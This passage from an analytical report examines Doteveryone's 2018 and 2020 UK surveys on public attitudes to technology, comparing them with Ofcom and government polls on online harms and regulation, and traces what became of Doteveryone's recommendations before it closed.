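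Some people may also be able to act but decide that it isn't worth it. In the 2018 survey, 46% said they disliked companies collecting their information but accepted it for the quality and convenience of the services. In 2020, 79% knew about targeted advertising but only 39% were concerned about it. The survey results fit both this simpler explanation and Doteveryone's, and each is probably true of some people, but neither survey asked people why they had not acted.

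Having a choice does not always make people feel in control either. Some websites now ask visitors to accept personalised adverts or pay for access. In the ICO's *Public Attitudes on Information Rights Survey 2025* (2025), only 19% said they felt in control when facing this choice, though even the most common answer, "sceptical", was given by only 24%. 42% were not entirely sure what the options meant.

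### Concern about harms and experience of complaining

People worried most about harms they might encounter in daily life. In 2020, 84% were concerned about children seeing inappropriate material, 83% about scams and 74% about bullying. Decisions made by AI concerned 58%, compared with 40% for facial recognition and 39% for targeted advertising. The survey was conducted more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so respondents are unlikely to have been thinking of chatbots. They may have been thinking of automated decisions about loans or jobs, but the published figures don't show which decisions worried them.

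Women and older people tended to be more worried. Richer and poorer people were about equally worried, although richer people knew more about data collection. Doteveryone published no 2018 figures for the same list.

Only 34% of respondents knew where to go for help with a problem online. Among those who had reported something to a website or app, only half thought it had been effective. Of all respondents, 26% said they had reported a problem and nothing had happened. One focus group participant doubted that anyone was monitoring the report buttons.

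The 26% figure is based on the impressions of the people who complained. A company may have reviewed a post and left it up after deciding that it broke no rules, and the person who reported it could reasonably say that nothing happened. An explanation would at least have told them that someone had looked at the post. Among respondents, 55% wanted more places to seek help and 53% wanted a simpler procedure for reporting technology companies.

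## Regulation: public demand, Doteveryone's conclusions and what followed

In the 2020 survey, 58% of respondents thought there was too little regulation of the technology sector, 23% thought the amount was about right and 2% thought there was too much. The remaining 17% presumably didn't know. Among people with an opinion, about 70% thought there was too little.

"The technology sector" is a broad term. Someone worried about bullying on social media and someone worried about how a delivery app treats its drivers could both have answered "too little" and wanted quite different laws. Others may have given that answer because they had not heard of existing rules. One focus group participant said, "If there is regulation we don't know about it," almost two years after GDPR took effect.

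Miller and colleagues also asked who should take the most responsibility for technology's impact on people and society. People most often chose the government (53%), followed by independent regulators (48%). But only 35% thought the government was among the groups most able to influence that impact, compared with 43% for regulators and 41% for the leaders of technology companies. Some people evidently wanted the government to take responsibility but doubted that it could. One participant pointed out that the companies are global and asked which government was responsible for them.

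### Whether people would accept the costs

In two further questions, respondents had to choose between opposing statements. In the first, 59% preferred more controls on offensive or harmful material, even if they missed content they might have found interesting, while 41% preferred fewer controls so that they could make up their own minds. In the second, 64% wanted the government to regulate all online services more heavily, even if this made it harder for smaller services to make money and left people with fewer services to choose from. The other 36% wanted lighter regulation, even if consumers had less protection.

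Each pair of figures adds up to 100%, so the published results have no middle answer and no "don't know". But many people have no settled view on such things, and about a third of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with another statement in the same survey. If a third also had no preference here and split evenly between the two options, the 59% would consist of about 42% who wanted more controls and 17% who had to pick something. The 64% for heavier regulation would consist of about 47% and 17%. The results show that people clearly lean towards protection when pressed, but not that most of them hold that view firmly.

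Only the second pair is really about regulation. The first pair also doesn't mention the government, and controls on what people see can include a filter that a parent switches on or a platform's own ban on nudity.

Miller and colleagues concluded that most people would accept the limitations that regulation might bring. Whether they would probably depends on who loses out. In Doteveryone's 2018 survey, 61% of respondents found it unacceptable, and 31% acceptable, for a bank to close their local branch to pay for protecting its customers better from fraud. Most respondents in 2020 would have found it easier to picture losing a local branch than to picture a small online service that never launched.

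### Whether demand for regulation had grown

The two surveys can't show whether demand for regulation had grown, because they asked different questions. In 2018, respondents chose who should enforce rules to make companies treat their customers, staff and society fairly. 66% chose the government, 61% the companies themselves and 60% a new independent body. The 2020 survey asked who should take the *most* responsibility, which encourages people to name fewer groups. Its figures for the government and independent regulators are 12 or 13 points lower, but this doesn't mean support for regulation had fallen.

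Ofcom's surveys are more useful here because they asked internet users the same question three times: should there be more, less or about the same amount of regulation of social media as there is today?

| Fieldwork | Adults interviewed | Wanted more regulation of social media |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June–1 July 2018 | 1,686 | 52% |
| 23 February–31 March 2019 | 2,057 | 70% |
| 3 January–9 February 2020 | 2,080 | 66% |

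The first figure comes from Ofcom's *Internet users’ experience of harm online* (2018), the second from its *Internet users’ concerns about and experience of potential online harms* (2019) and the third from its *Internet users’ experience of potential online harms* (2020).

The 18-point rise between the first two surveys far exceeds the margin of error of about three points, but the method also changed. Kantar ran the 2018 survey as part of an omnibus, a regular survey in which several clients buy space, and Jigsaw Research ran the later two as dedicated surveys. All three used face-to-face interviews in people's homes.

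Much of the rise is probably real rather than an effect of the new method, because it was specific to online services. If the method had simply made people keener on regulation, support for more regulation of television should have risen too. Instead, it fell from 23% to 20% for the public service channels, while support for more regulation of video-sharing sites rose from 46% to 64%. News coverage may have contributed to the rise. The 2019 interviews took place amid reports of the Christchurch attacks, in which a gunman livestreamed the murder of worshippers at a mosque, and of the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had viewed material about self-harm online.

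The four-point fall in 2020 is only just outside the margin of error. Ofcom noted that there were fewer social media controversies during that fieldwork, and that more people believed rules already existed (74%, up from 59%). They did not necessarily have legal rules in mind. In 2019, only 17% of people thought a watchdog with legal powers was in charge, while the rest of the 59% thought companies set their own rules or had set up an industry body.

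The Cambridge Analytica scandal came between Doteveryone's first fieldwork and Ofcom's first survey six months later. It seems unlikely to have made people less keen on regulation, so demand was probably higher in early 2020 than in December 2017, although Doteveryone's own figures can't confirm this.

### A poll that seems to disagree

A June 2020 poll appears to contradict the 58%. Deltapoll conducted it for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government advisory body that had helped to fund Doteveryone's survey. According to CDEI's *Trust in Technology Public Attitudes Survey* (2020), 43% of 2,012 adults trusted that the right rules were in place for the responsible use of digital technology, 30% neither agreed nor disagreed, and 23% disagreed.

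The difference is probably due mainly to the question's introduction, which told people to think specifically about technology used in the UK's response to COVID-19, such as health data that could help to forecast local outbreaks. A person could trust the rules on health data and still think Facebook was regulated too lightly. The support was also mild, as only 8% agreed strongly. Even in this context, 44% said they would not know where to raise a concern, while 25% said they would.

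Later UK government polling supports this explanation. *Public attitudes to digital regulation* (2023) found that 31% of people in late 2021 agreed that there was enough regulation of the digital technology sector to protect their interests, and that this share fell to 27% by the summer of 2022. This was also an agree-or-disagree statement, but it had no link to the pandemic. With more than 4,000 people in each round, chance is unlikely to explain the fall. Older people were the least satisfied, with 16% of over-55s agreeing in 2022 compared with 36% of people under 35.

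More recent research has concentrated on artificial intelligence. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, used a survey of the National Centre for Social Research's opinion panel to compare people by political outlook. Support for regulating AI was as high among people with right-wing views as among those with left-wing views, even though the left-wing group was more concerned about most of the uses the survey covered. Earlier studies in the United States, by contrast, found that conservatives tend to see AI as risky but oppose government oversight of it. The British result concerns only one technology and can't show whether Doteveryone's 58% still held in 2025, but it suggests that demand for regulation in the UK is not confined to one political side.

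### Doteveryone's overall conclusion

Miller and colleagues concluded that two years of scandals, promised laws and ethics initiatives had had "little tangible impact" on people's experience of technology or their attitudes to it.

The evidence that attitudes changed is mixed. Resignation and the gap between personal and societal benefit hardly changed, but strong approval of the internet fell by 12 points and more people believed that companies sell data. The report gives no earlier figure for views on regulation, but Ofcom's surveys point to a substantial change.

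There is even less evidence of how people's experience changed, because the questions about reporting problems were new in 2020. An unchanged percentage also does not prove that events had no effect, since a scandal may have put some people off technology while a useful new product won others over.

A narrower version of the conclusion is better supported, that two years of public debate had not made people feel less powerless. The report plausibly suggests that this was because the many policy initiatives since 2018 had changed little in practice. In May 2020 the online harms law was still a proposal, and much of the other activity was reviews and market studies.

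Roger Taylor, who chaired the CDEI, said at the online launch panel that the findings largely matched the CDEI's own research, Computer Weekly reported. Taylor said people generally saw technology as beneficial but recognised its potential harms and did not trust companies to deal with them unless the government stepped in. Taylor added that a regulator would need ways to access new technologies and understand their effects. This support is informed but not independent, because the CDEI had a part in the project.

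### The recommendations and the findings behind them

| Recommendation | Main findings behind it |
|---|---|
| An independent Office for Responsible Technology | 58% saw too little regulation; 53% looked to the government and 48% to independent regulators |
| Design standards that make services transparent and give people real choices | Only 25% thought it important to know how a company secures their data and were finding this out |
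| A media literacy strategy that gives people chances to act within the services they use | People knew more about data but took protective steps only occasionally |
| Better complaints handling, with oversight by the new online harms regulator | 26% had reported a problem and said nothing happened |
| Super-complaints, and public money for charities that help people with online harms | 34% knew where to get help; 67% felt they had no say in what companies do |

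Most of these ideas predate the evidence in the right-hand column. Doteveryone's February 2018 report had already called for transparent design patterns, accessible ways to report concerns and a single place for the public to turn to. Later that year, *Regulating for Responsible Technology* proposed the Office itself. The 2020 survey gave Doteveryone fresh support for proposals it had already made.

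The support is also fairly general. The published findings include no question on whether people wanted a new body to coordinate regulators, or whether charities should be able to complain on their behalf. The closest evidence of support for the Office is from 2018, when 60% wanted an independent body to enforce fair treatment. Someone who thinks there is too little regulation might want more staff for Ofcom rather than a new body.

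The case for better complaints handling is stronger, and Ofcom's 2020 survey supports it. Among adults who had reported harmful content, 58% were satisfied with the outcome. The content was removed in almost half of cases, but many people never learned what had happened. Doteveryone wanted companies to give feedback at every step, which would address that problem.

The two surveys differ on how common the problem is. Only 19% of Ofcom's respondents had ever reported harmful content, whereas 26% of Doteveryone's said they had reported a problem without result. Doteveryone's "problem" could include a faulty order or a missing refund, which may account for much of the difference. Its online respondents may also use the internet more than people who answer the door to an interviewer.

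### What happened to the proposals

The government did not create the Office for Responsible Technology. Doteveryone had wanted it to close gaps between regulators, supply them with expertise, give the public and policymakers evidence about technology, and help people get redress.

The nearest equivalent is the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the ICO and Ofcom announced on 1 July 2020. It covers part of the first task but does not handle complaints from the public. In its launch document, the forum described itself as a non-statutory body that makes no decisions and gives its members no formal advice or direction. Its aims included sharing knowledge between the regulators and working with their counterparts abroad.

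The Forum appeared seven weeks after Doteveryone's report, but this timing is not evidence that the report led to it. Ofcom's *UK regulators join forces to ensure online services work well* (2020) presents the Forum as a way of strengthening existing cooperation, and gives the challenges of digital markets and the end of the EU transition period as reasons for acting then.

Doteveryone wanted the CMA to work with the ICO on design standards, starting with companies that had "strategic market status", meaning the platforms where people spend most of their time online. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Plan of work for 2021 to 2022* said that the CMA would set up a Digital Markets Unit in April 2021 to oversee a new competition regime. The CMA did not get the legal powers for this until the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets it designate a company as having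 strategic market status in a particular digital activity and then impose rules on its conduct, including rules to promote trust and transparency. In October 2025 it designated Google in general search, and then Apple and Google in mobile platforms.

These powers resemble what Doteveryone asked for, but they exist mainly to protect competition, and the CMA has to apply them company by company. They do not set a general standard for how consent notices or settings menus should work.

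The government's Online Media Literacy Strategy, published in July 2021, concentrated on supporting and coordinating the organisations that teach media literacy. Doteveryone had placed more emphasis on the services themselves, where a well-placed setting might help someone who would never attend a course.

The proposals on complaints came closest to becoming law. The government chose Ofcom as the regulator for online safety, and the Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to have transparent complaints procedures that are easy to use, including for children. Ofcom enforces that duty but does not settle individual disputes. The Act mainly covers illegal content and child protection, so it offers little help with complaints about refunds.

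The Act also introduced super-complaints, which let an eligible organisation complain to Ofcom that the features of online services, or the conduct of the companies behind them, create a material risk of significant harm. Doteveryone wanted super-complainants to demand redress for groups of people and take on disputes that individuals had failed to resolve. A super-complaint under the Act can alert Ofcom to a widespread problem, but it does not win compensation for the people affected. The government had asked for views on super-complaints before Doteveryone's report, in its Online Harms White Paper of April 2019.

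In its closing review, Doteveryone said that its work had "helped shape the direction of technology regulation", especially on online harms, facial recognition and procurement. This is the organisation's own assessment, but it may be true. Doteveryone was active in those debates and quoted praise from Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the House of Lords committee on artificial intelligence. However, many charities, regulators and MPs were pressing for similar measures at the time.

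### The closure

On the day it published the 2020 report, Doteveryone (2020) posted an account of its Online Resolution Service, a prototype of a shared website for complaints about online services. On 28 May it announced that it was ending its work, so it did not stay to campaign for its recommendations.

Doteveryone explained that the debate about technology's effect on society had become mainstream and now involved many other organisations. Catherine Miller, by then interim chief executive, said the survey showed there was "still a lot of work to do". The Open Data Institute (2020) announced the same day that it would take over TechTransformed, Doteveryone's set of methods for helping companies think through the consequences of their products.

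The research went to the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI and agreed to keep the work public. The institute took over maintaining Doteveryone's website, where the reports from both surveys remain available. Doteveryone never ran a third survey.
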